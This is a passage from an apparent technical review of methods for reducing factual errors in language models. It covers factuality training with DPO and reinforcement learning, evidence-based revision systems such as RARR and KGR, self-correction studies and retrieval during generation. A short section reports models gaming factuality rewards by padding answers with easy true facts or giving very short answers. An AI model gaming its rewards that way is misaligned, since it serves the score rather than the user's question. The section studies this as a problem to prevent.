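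When the travel guide comes up, all four drafts are wrong 41% of the time, and no scorer can help.

The scorer also makes mistakes. Suppose it approves 90% of correct drafts and 36% of wrong ones, and the program picks a draft at random from those approved, or from all four if none are.

| | Perfect scorer | Imperfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Four independent drafts | 0.96 | 0.75 |
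| Four drafts from the same search result | 0.80 | 0.66 |

With this scorer, generating more drafts would hardly help. A randomly chosen approved draft is right with probability 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.162), or about 0.75, however many drafts there are. A scorer with finer grades than pass or fail could do better, but only if correct drafts tend to get higher grades. The calculation also assumes that the scorer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the scorer also uses the travel guide, it will favor the drafts that say 1934.

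### Training on pairs of drafts

Scoring several drafts for every question takes a lot of compute. Developers can instead score drafts once, during training, so that the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach for long answers, without human labelling, in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They generated ten biographies for each of 296 people, scored them with FActScore against Wikipedia, and compared every pair about the same person. In each pair, the higher-scoring biography became the preferred one, y⁺, and the other became the rejected one, y⁻.

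They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that minimises

−log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before this training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred biography gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how far p may move from p₀.

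For Llama 2 7B, the average number of incorrect claims in biographies of 59 other people fell from 5.19 to 2.00, while correct claims rose from 12.19 to 17.06. The share of incorrect claims fell from 29.9% to 10.5% on biographies and from 36.5% to 21.7% on medical questions. FActScore supplied both the training signal and these results, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. When Tian and colleagues had people check answers from the older Llama 1, accuracy on biographies also rose, from 58.2% to 84.6%. The sentences also became simpler and less conversational.

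### Rewards from retrieved evidence

In preference tuning, the drafts come from the model before training, so they become less representative of its output as it changes. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by having the current model write new drafts throughout training. A common method, GRPO, generates a group of drafts for each prompt and compares each draft's reward with the group's average. It then makes drafts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

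Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a reward of either 1 or 0. For each training prompt, they collected up to ten web pages in advance. A program retrieved the eight most relevant chunks for each draft, and a language model looked for contradictions between them and the draft. The reward was 1 if it found none and 0 otherwise. Training maximised the average of

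r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where r is the reward and the second term penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour.

With an all-or-nothing reward, a model can't make up for an error by adding true statements. If a draft wrongly gives 1934 as a bridge's opening year and adds nine true statements about the bridge, 90% of its claims are correct, but its reward is still 0. However, a draft gets a reward of 1 if it makes a false statement that the retrieved pages don't contradict, or if it only says "I don't know". If every draft in a group gets the same reward, comparing their rewards doesn't show which draft to prefer.

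Training with the binary reward reduced the share of incorrect claims in long answers from Qwen3-8B, a 2025 reasoning model, from 61.9% to 37.5%. Training with VeriScore as the reward lowered it almost as far, to 40.6%, but reduced general helpfulness more. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, the score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore and only to 53.9 with the binary reward. In biographies, the binary reward reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

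On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, mainly because the model learned to say it did not know. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. By these figures, the share of all PopQA questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%.

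Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, instead gave partial credit. Their reward for a draft with T claims, of which F are supported, is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · R

The first term measures precision, and the second rewards detail. R is 1 if a judge model prefers the draft to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. To make scoring practical during training, the researchers sped up VeriScore from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds.

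After training, the share of unsupported claims from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, averaged over six sets of questions, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. A judge preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time, so there was no sign that they had become less helpful. The researchers did not have people check the claims, and they note that training may have tuned the model to the kinds of answers that score well on VeriScore.

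Rewards can also apply to the reasoning that some models write before they answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards each reasoning sentence that the evidence supports, in addition to rewarding a correct final answer.

### How models raise the score without becoming more useful

A model can raise its precision by saying less, or by padding an answer with true statements that are easy to make. In early training, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It identified him as an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law but no further details about him.

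They tested different versions of their reward to see which prevented this.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
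| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together gave the highest precision, but the judge preferred those answers least because they contained more general facts with little bearing on the question. The main model's reward therefore used precision and relevance but not detail. That reward still slightly favors longer answers, because the precision term gives 1/2 to an answer with one claim that is supported and 10/11 to an answer with ten claims that are all supported.

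The binary reward is more vulnerable to the opposite exploit, giving very short answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained model learned to do this, which reduced errors but also made its answers less helpful.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, addressed the loss of content more directly. They had language models write a checklist for each question, listing what a good answer must include and what it could usefully add. Their full reward weighted grounding at 0.5, checklist coverage at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1. The grounding score was 1 only if the judge found no unsupported or contradictory sentence. These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

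| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of the checklist | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Grounding | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Checklist | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Grounding, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The full reward improved both grounding and coverage, but its gain in grounding was less than half that of the stricter reward. Coverage is a somewhat favourable test for the full reward, since training used the same kind of checklist. Wang and colleagues also gave a small penalty to answers too short to judge, because in early trials another model quickly learned to shorten its answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also prepares a checklist of facts in advance, but combines it with a general quality score and a penalty for excessive length.

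### An independent comparison

The researchers who designed each method reported the gains above. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods for training models to be more factual, including *Learning to Reason for Factuality* but not the binary reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested all the versions the same way. None of the five substantially improved on the original model.

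The reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* slightly lowered the precision of biographies, from 35.1% to 34.2%. After the researchers removed irrelevant claims, F1 rose from 0.325 to 0.342, a small but statistically significant gain. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Another method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims.

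This result is limited evidence against *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The rerun used a tenth of the published training steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights, and the reward did not rise during training. A full run might have worked, but the comparison does show that the published gains are hard to obtain with less training.

### Knowledge that ends up in the weights

Tian and colleagues point out that their method needs the scorer only during training. Afterwards, the model answers without a search or a second draft, so each answer takes no more computation than before. The external knowledge then affects answers only through the model's weights.

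This kind of training seems to teach a model when to hold back more than it teaches new facts. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to guess instead of declining, its accuracy on PopQA was 20.2% before training and 20.6% afterwards. Wang and colleagues' rewards also did little to supply missing knowledge. After training, almost every biography that Qwen3-4B wrote from memory still contained at least one unsupported sentence, whichever reward they used.

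The model also can't reflect later corrections to its source. If the bridge record wrongly gave 1934 during training, the model could still answer 1934 after an archivist corrected the record.

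## Revising drafts with retrieved evidence

Revision with retrieved evidence can supply the right fact even when every draft is wrong. The system usually writes a draft, searches for evidence about its claims, and changes whatever the evidence contradicts. Fewer researchers have worked on this than on retrieval before writing. Of the approaches with external sources that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 58% retrieve evidence before the model answers and 18% retrieve it afterward.

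### Questions, a search and a small edit

Several later systems build on *RARR* (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) or are compared with it. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) designed it to repair text from any model. A second language model, Google's PaLM, carries out most of the steps, guided by a few examples in its prompt. Suppose the draft is "Construction of the bridge began in 1928. It opened in 1934."

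1. PaLM writes questions that cover the draft's claims, such as "When did construction of the bridge begin?" and "When did the bridge open?"
2. A program sends each question to Google Search, divides the top five pages into passages of four sentences, and keeps the passage most relevant to the question.
3. PaLM states the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the passage implies, then decides whether they agree. For the opening year, the draft implies 1934 and the official record implies 1931.
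4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words to change and rewrites the draft, altering as little else as possible. Here it replaces 1934 with 1931. A program rejects very large edits.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat for each passage, and each edit starts from the latest revised text. The system also returns up to five passages as references.

Searching with questions works better than searching with the draft's own sentences, because searching for a sentence tends to find pages that repeat it. For example, one draft stated that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence found an article making the same claim, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that gave South Carolina as the answer.

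The agreement check prevents needless edits. When Gao and colleagues removed it, PaLM changed a sentence that said a starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef on ocean currents. Given a passage describing ballast water as a common route for invasive marine species, PaLM replaced ocean currents with ballast water, although the passage did not contradict the original sentence.

### Attribution and preservation

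An editor could make any draft agree with the evidence by deleting it and pasting in a retrieved page. Gao and colleagues therefore use two measures. Attribution, A, is the share of sentences in the revised text that the evidence fully supports, so it measures faithfulness to the retrieved passages. Preservation, P, measures how much of the original text x survives in the revised text y:

P = I · max(1 − L(x, y) / length(x), 0)

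I is 1 if a human rater judges that the revision keeps the original's intent, and 0 otherwise. L is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn x into y. The harmonic mean of the two measures, 2AP / (A + P), is low if either one is low.

The bridge draft has 60 characters, and correcting the year changes one of them, so preservation is 59/60, or 0.98. Attribution rises from 1/2 to 1, and the combined score is 0.99. Replacing the draft with an unrelated page would reduce both preservation and the combined score to 0.

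The main tests used 150 passages from each of three sources: PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, its reasoning on yes/no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, and conversational replies from LaMDA, an older Google chatbot. The tests compared RARR with EFEC, an editor trained on Wikipedia passages, and with LaMDA's own revision step. These are the human ratings for the answers to Natural Questions.

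| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% | 24.9 |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% | 57.0 |

RARR also had the highest combined score on the other two sets, with 45.9 and 41.5. EFEC raised attribution more, but often by reducing a whole passage to one sentence.

More than half of the sentences still lacked support from the evidence after RARR revised them. When the researchers edited 30 of the passages by hand, they reached full attribution while preserving 88% of the text, so a better system could do much more. RARR falls short partly because evidence is hard to find for general statements such as "video games require electricity," which few web pages include. It also tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for, even false ones.

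A revision can improve attribution but introduce a factual error. One draft correctly stated that a police drama had aired on NBC. RARR retrieved a page advertising reruns on another channel, MeTV, and changed NBC to MeTV. Another draft said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged. After revision, answers extracted from the Natural Questions passages were about 5% more accurate, but accuracy on the yes/no questions fell slightly.

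### An editor trained on deliberate mistakes

RARR runs PaLM, with its 540 billion parameters, many times for each draft. Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023), in *PURR*, trained a much smaller model to do the editing. They had no large collection of false statements paired with corrections and evidence, so they made one:

1. They started with about 6,000 questions and ran a web search for each.
2. GPT-3.5 summarised up to four relevant passages, which produced a clean statement y that the passages supported.
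3. GPT-3.5 then added plausible mistakes to y, which produced a corrupted statement x.
4. They trained the editor to recover y from x and the evidence E, by maximising P(y | x, E).

In one training example, the head coach of an American football team became an assistant coach, and 23 years of experience became 19. The editor combines the passages with Fusion-in-Decoder. Its training data included some irrelevant passages so that the editor would learn to ignore them. Creating the training data cost about $250.

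On the same three test sets, PURR's combined scores were 72.2, 62.3 and 47.7, compared with 67.2, 59.6 and 42.2 for RARR. These scores are automatic and leave out the human judgement of intent, so RARR's are higher here than in the human ratings. On the Natural Questions passages, PURR raised attribution from 44.8% to 59.8% and never damaged a passage that was already almost fully supported. Chen and colleagues report that PURR runs orders of magnitude faster than editing with a large prompted model.

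### Revising from a knowledge graph

A draft can mention people or places that the question does not. If someone asks when Frédéric Chopin's father was born, a look-up based on the question finds triples about Frédéric but may miss those about his father, Nicolas. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, use the draft to guide the look-up. Their system, KGR, runs a cycle of five steps, with a language model doing all the work except the look-up itself:

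1. It extracts the claims from the draft, such as "Nicolas Chopin was born on June 17, 1771".
2. It identifies the important entities in the claims and retrieves their triples from Wikidata.
3. It selects the relevant triples, reading them in batches.
4. It compares each claim with the selected triples and suggests a correction. Wikidata gives Nicolas's birth date as April 15, 1771.
5. It rewrites the draft using the suggestions.

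The cycle can then start again with the revised draft. LLM-Augmenter, another system from 2023, also repeats its revisions. Repetition can catch errors that depend on earlier ones, like the unchanged conclusion about Homer Simpson. In another example, a draft wrongly placed a man's death in Moscow, then named the region whose capital is Moscow. The first round changed the city to Rome but kept the Russian region, which the second round changed to Lazio.

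Guan and colleagues tested KGR on 50 questions from each of three sets. The table gives exact-match scores with ChatGPT.

| Method | Simple Question | Mintaka | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 22.0 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Triples about the question, in the prompt | 54.0 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| CRITIC (revision with web search) | 12.0 | 51.0 | 30.6 |
| KGR | 58.0 | 53.1 | 32.7 |

With so few questions, one answer changes a score by about two points, so KGR's lead over the second row is two or three answers on each set. ChatGPT also scored 53.1 on Mintaka when asked to reason step by step without the graph.

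Most of KGR's failures came from choosing the wrong entities or triples. The later steps were more reliable. On HotpotQA, the first round fixed most of the errors KGR could fix, and further rounds did little harm. CRITIC tended to get worse with more rounds because its web searches returned different evidence each time.

### When revision makes a draft worse

The effect of revision depends on how often it fixes wrong claims and how often it spoils correct ones. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derive a formula for this. With the letters changed, it is

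error after revision = e(1 − r·s) + (1 − e)·f·d

Here e is the share of claims in the draft that are wrong. The checker detects a share r of these, and the editor repairs a share s of those detected. The checker also wrongly flags a share f of the correct claims, and revision makes a share d of those flagged claims wrong. The first term covers errors that survive revision, and the second covers errors that revision introduces.

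Suppose that f is 0.05 and d is 0.5. The other values below are also invented.

| Situation | e | r | s | Error after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor draft, good evidence | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Poor draft, checker misses most errors | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Poor draft, editor rarely finds the right fact | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Accurate draft, good evidence | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

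In the last row, the checker and editor are as good as in the first, but revision raises the error rate by half. There are few errors to fix and many correct claims to spoil. The two effects balance when

e = f·d / (r·s + f·d)

which is about 0.034 with these values. Revising every draft would therefore do harm if fewer than about 3.4% of the original claims were wrong.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) expresses the same condition in terms of accuracy. When 75% of answers are correct, the share of wrong answers that revision fixes must be more than three times the share of correct answers that it spoils. When 95% are correct, it must be more than 19 times as large.

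In his experiments, revision helped or hurt depending on the information added. Llama 3.2 alone solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems, but only 67.4% after it was given solutions from Mistral, a weaker model. It corrected 32 wrong answers but made 114 correct ones wrong. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after it was given Llama's solutions, with 263 answers corrected and 10 made wrong.

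### Finding the error is harder than fixing it

Polat and colleagues measured these rates in a system that checks chemical facts. The system extracts a claim, such as a compound's molecular formula, and compares it with a database. If they disagree, it gives the model the correct value and asks for a new answer. Among answers that stated a molecular formula, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. The checker caught 82% of the errors, and the model repaired 97% of those. With these rates, and ignoring false alarms, the formula for the remaining error rate gives 4.5%.

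The benefit went almost entirely to the models that made the most mistakes.

| Model | Wrong formulas before | Wrong formulas after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |

The changes for the last two models were too small to be statistically significant. The same method significantly improved both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on the half-lives of rare isotopes, where they made more mistakes.

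For every kind of fact in the main test, the models repaired at least 80% of the errors the checker found. Detection rates varied much more. The checker caught only 19% of wrong formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), and the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%. Detection can also fail because of simple formatting differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but the system corrected almost none of them because the model used subscript characters the program could not read.

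The researchers then tried to catch more errors by flagging any formation energy that varied when a model answered several times. Detection rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. Correct values varied too, so for Claude Sonnet 5 the method also flagged 94% of the correct answers. The flag doesn't supply the correct value either, and only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model tried again.

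A reference database can also cause false alarms. For band gaps, a property of semiconductors, the database held calculated values that are systematically lower than measured ones. A simple check marked 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct measured values.

The system made about 1.75 times as many model calls as answering once would. It searched only when a check failed, so it needed less than a third as many retrievals as a system that retrieved for every prompt.

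### Revision without evidence

Chain-of-verification resembles RARR but is self-correction, because it uses no search or other source of external knowledge. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), Llama 65B writes a draft, writes questions about it, answers them from its own weights, and revises the draft to match the answers.

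Verification can still improve a draft, because models often answer a direct question more accurately than they write a list. When Llama was asked to list politicians born in a certain city, only about 17% of the names it gave were correct. It answered about 70% of the questions correctly when asked about each name separately. Verification raised the share of correct names to 36% by shortening the lists. The average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, though the number of correct ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

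The model should answer the questions without seeing its draft, because it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes when it can see them. In biographies, FActScore rose from 55.9 to 60.8 when the model could see the draft and to 63.7 when it could not. An extra step that compared each answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4. The number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3, so the number of supported facts stayed at roughly nine. But on a set of questions with several short answers, both precision and recall improved.

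Simply asking a model to review its answer worked less well. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on school mathematics problems and common-sense questions. They also ran a version in which they used an answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | Review with the answer key |
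|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 85.5% |

Earlier reports of successful self-correction had used an answer key, which nobody has in practice. Without one, GPT-4 got 8 fewer of 200 mathematics answers right after reviewing its work. Reitich points out that only nine of its first answers were wrong, so the review must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones.

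*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, gave a similar result with five newer models that answered without a reasoning mode. Self-correction improved 233 answers but worsened 342, usually because a model found a problem that wasn't there. Results fell most on easy questions, which fits the formula, since more of the first answers to them were correct. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompted models had successfully corrected themselves in general tasks, but it found that correction worked well with reliable outside feedback.

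### Do reasoning models change the result?

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and often correct themselves as they do. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in 21–55% of their responses, compared with 3–15% for similar models without reasoning training. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that they have little or none of the "blind spot" that leads other models to leave their own errors uncorrected. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether a model starts looking for a mistake. On that benchmark, Qwen3-14B scored 0.117 without its reasoning mode and 0.843 with it. Adding only the word "Wait" to its output raised the score without reasoning mode to 0.868.

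Having a model review its answer in a separate step now also helps on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. The gains were largest on logic puzzles where a model can easily check its solution against every condition. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Results were mixed on a hard exam that requires expert knowledge. DeepSeek rose from 13.5% to 20%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it corrected 10.6% of all answers and turned another 9.3% from right to wrong.

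Stronger models may also have less to gain because their remaining mistakes are harder to find. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 eventually corrected 68% of its errors, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 20%. Calculation slips, which are easier to catch on a second look than a wrong approach is, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's.

The early negative result therefore no longer holds for every kind of task, but it still seems to hold for facts that a model doesn't know. A model can check its answer to a logic puzzle against the puzzle itself, but a question about when a bridge opened doesn't help it decide between 1931 and 1934. Polat and colleagues asked their four models, all recent, to criticise and revise their own answers without the database. The error rate for formulas changed by at most one percentage point. For formation energies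 it rose from 31% to 38%, because the models corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-verification without a search did no better.

### Correcting news summaries

Recent systems for revising longer text mostly keep the older design. *FactCorrector* (2026), for example, uses a critic and a refiner to correct long answers. News summaries are a demanding test because one wrong word can change the meaning of an otherwise correct summary.

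In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) used GPT-4o mini to edit 819 short summaries with RARR and chain-of-verification. The summaries came from SummEdits, a collection in which many summaries contain small deliberate errors. An entailment model estimated how strongly each edited summary contradicted a correct one, and a judge model rated its factuality, both out of 100.

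| Source of the evidence | Contradiction (lower is better) | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own memory | 40 | 62 |
| DuckDuckGo results | 40 | 49 |
| Google results | 32 | 56 |
| Bing results | 35 | 60 |
| The original article | 19 | 67 |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction needs external search, but their results only partly support this. Google and Bing reduced contradictions and raised a separate score for overall quality, but all three search engines lowered the factuality rating. Only the original article, which a system would not always have, improved both measures in the table. The short extracts on the search results page worked better than passages from the full pages, which often added irrelevant material.

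When chain-of-verification was also given access to search, it often expanded the summary instead of correcting it. For example, one summary wrongly credited biologists with a discovery made through the James Webb Space Telescope, and the revised version explained at length that the telescope is not for biological observations. In a small test with 25 people, RARR's revisions received an average rating of 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for chain-of-verification's. Searches cost $5 per 1,000 queries with Google and $10 with Bing.

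*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, August 2026) describes MECV, a system meant to avoid excessive rewriting. It checks each claim against the original article, Wikipedia and a web search. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average is above 0.5, a third model, Qwen-Plus, changes only the words at fault. The process repeats up to three times.

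The test used 100 SummEdits summaries, 43 correct and 57 with errors. A factuality score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100.

| Summaries | Factuality before | Factuality after | Contradiction before | Contradiction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (43) | 99 | 99 | 2 | 2 |
| With errors (57) | 67 | 69 | 72 | 69 |

MECV left the correct summaries alone, so f was close to zero. But most errors remained, even though the system had the start of the original article as evidence. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen-Plus, the system changed none of the 100 summaries. Qwen-Plus also produced the factuality scores, so it was partly scoring its own edits. Each summary took about 60 seconds, which is a long time for so few corrections.

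Xie and Ni report that MECV beat RARR with Bing by 22 points on factuality and made far smaller edits. Neither comparison is fair, because Xie and Ni copied RARR's scores from Vladika and colleagues, who used a different sample and judge. In Xie and Ni's sample, the summaries scored 81 before any editing, compared with 60 for RARR's revisions in the earlier study. To measure edits, Xie and Ni compared each revision with the unedited text, while Vladika and colleagues compared it with the correct summary.

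In a separate test, three people rated 50 summaries before and after correction, without knowing which version was which. The average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is hard to reconcile with a system that changed only a small fraction of the summaries in the main test. If it had edited one summary in ten, the edited summaries would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points.

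## Systems that combine the three, and direct comparisons

A system that revises a draft with evidence uses two of the three ways, because its editor reads that evidence as input. Other systems mix them further, for instance by searching partway through an answer or changing the decoding rule after a failed check. The easiest way to classify such a system is step by step, according to whether external knowledge changes the prompt, the choice of tokens or what happens to finished text.

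### Searching when the next sentence looks uncertain

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which decides before each sentence whether to search:

1. The model writes a temporary next sentence without any documents.
2. If every token in it has a probability of at least θ, the program keeps the sentence.
3. Otherwise, the program removes the uncertain words and searches with the rest. In another version, a second model turns the uncertain words into questions.
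4. The model writes the sentence again with the search results in its prompt.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and the temporary sentence is "The bridge opened in 1934", with a probability of 0.60 for the year. Because 0.60 is below θ, FLARE searches for "The bridge opened in". It leaves out the year because a search for a false sentence can return misleading pages. The search finds the official record, which gives the year as 1931 and might raise the probability of that year to 0.90. If the model had given 1934 a probability of 0.95, FLARE would have kept the mistake without searching.

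External knowledge enters only in step 4, so FLARE is a form of input fusion. Step 2 resembles feedback on a finished sentence, but it uses only the model's own probabilities. The temporary sentence shapes the search, as a draft does in RARR, but it isn't in the input when the model writes the final version.

The researchers tested FLARE with a version of GPT-3.5 on up to 500 questions from each set. These are the results for 2WikiMultiHopQA, where each answer requires several linked facts.

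| When the system searches | What it searches for | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Never | nothing | 28.2% |
| Once, before writing | the question | 39.4% |
| Every 16 tokens | the last 16 tokens | 43.2% |
| Before every sentence | the previous sentence | 39.0% |
| Before every sentence | the temporary next sentence | 48.8% |
| When the next sentence is uncertain (FLARE) | the temporary sentence without its uncertain words | 51.0% |

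Most of the gain over a single search came from searching for what the model was about to write. Searching selectively mainly reduced the number of searches on this set, where accuracy stopped rising once the system searched for about 60% of sentences. On the yes/no questions of StrategyQA, selective searching also prevented a loss of accuracy. A single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%.

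FLARE did not significantly improve results on Wizard of Wikipedia, where replies average about 20 tokens, or on a set of questions that need in-depth explanations. It also needs token probabilities and an extra model call for every search. Jiang and colleagues also tried prompting the model to write its own search commands, much as current models do, but this scored only 42.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. That model had learned the commands from a few examples in its prompt, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to search.

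### One candidate sentence per passage

Self-RAG trains the model to make these decisions itself. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, added tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary that stand for judgements, such as whether a passage fully supports a sentence. GPT-4 supplied thousands of example judgements, and a smaller model learned to imitate them. That model then inserted judgement tokens into 150,000 training examples. After training on these, Llama 2 writes each sentence as follows:

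1. It writes a token that indicates whether a search would help.
2. If so, a program retrieves several passages, and the model writes one candidate sentence from each.
3. For each candidate, the model also writes tokens that rate the passage's relevance, the passage's support for the sentence, and the sentence's usefulness.
4. The program scores the candidates, keeps the best two, and continues from both.

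The score adds the ratings to the candidate's probability:

score = p(sentence) + w₁ · relevance + w₂ · support + w₃ · usefulness

Each rating is the probability the model gives the best possible judgement, such as "fully supported". The default weights are 1, 1 and 0.5. In this invented example, three passages lead to three candidates for the bridge's opening year.

| Passage | Year in the candidate | p(sentence) | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Score |
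|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official record | 1931 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Travel guide with the wrong year | 1934 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Page on the bridge's tolls | 1934, from memory | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The support rating catches the third candidate because a page about tolls doesn't give the opening year. It can't catch the second because the model judges each sentence only against the passage it came from, and the travel guide gives 1934.

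Asai and colleagues call the weighted score a soft constraint, and they call an optional rule that discards unsupported sentences a hard constraint. Both act on complete sentences and don't change how each token is chosen, so they are feedback under the definitions used here. The passages enter by input fusion. The usefulness rating doesn't depend on the passages, so it doesn't count as external knowledge. Schreieder and colleagues put systems of this kind in a separate class, "in-generation", which made up 4% of the approaches with external sources in their review.

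The following results are for models with 7 billion parameters. The fine-tuned Llama 2 was trained on the same questions and answers as Self-RAG, but without passages or judgement tokens.

| System | Accuracy on PopQA | FActScore on biographies | Expected answers to ambiguous questions | Citation precision on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 alone | 14.7% | 44.5 | 7.9% | not given |
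| Llama 2 with passages | 38.2% | 78.0 | 15.2% | 2.9% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 with passages | 48.7% | 78.2 | 31.0% | 5.0% |
| Self-RAG | 54.9% | 81.2 | 30.0% | 66.9% |

For biographies, almost all of the improvement comes from putting passages in the prompt. Self-RAG's largest advantage is in citations, which are easier to get right when the model writes each sentence from one known passage. But ChatGPT with passages had almost the same citation precision (65.1%) and gave more of the expected answers (40.7%) without any of Self-RAG's training.

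The ablations, which removed one part at a time, suggest that feedback contributed to the results. Leaving out the support rating hurt results on the ambiguous questions, and always using only the top passage caused a large drop on both those questions and PopQA. But these tests used models trained on a third of the data, and only 150 of the ambiguous questions. Giving the support rating more weight improved citation precision but reduced fluency.

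### How criticism becomes input

Self-RAG uses its scores only to choose among sentences. LLM-Augmenter turns them into instructions for another attempt. Peng, Galley and colleagues (2023), in *Check Your Facts and Try Again*, built it around ChatGPT, whose weights and token probabilities they could not use. A program retrieves evidence K and puts it in the prompt, and ChatGPT writes a draft. A second program scores the draft against the evidence. If the score is too low, it adds a message to the prompt and asks again:

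first draft: y₁ from p(y | x, K)

feedback: f₁ = F(y₁, K)

second draft: y₂ from p(y | x, K, f₁)

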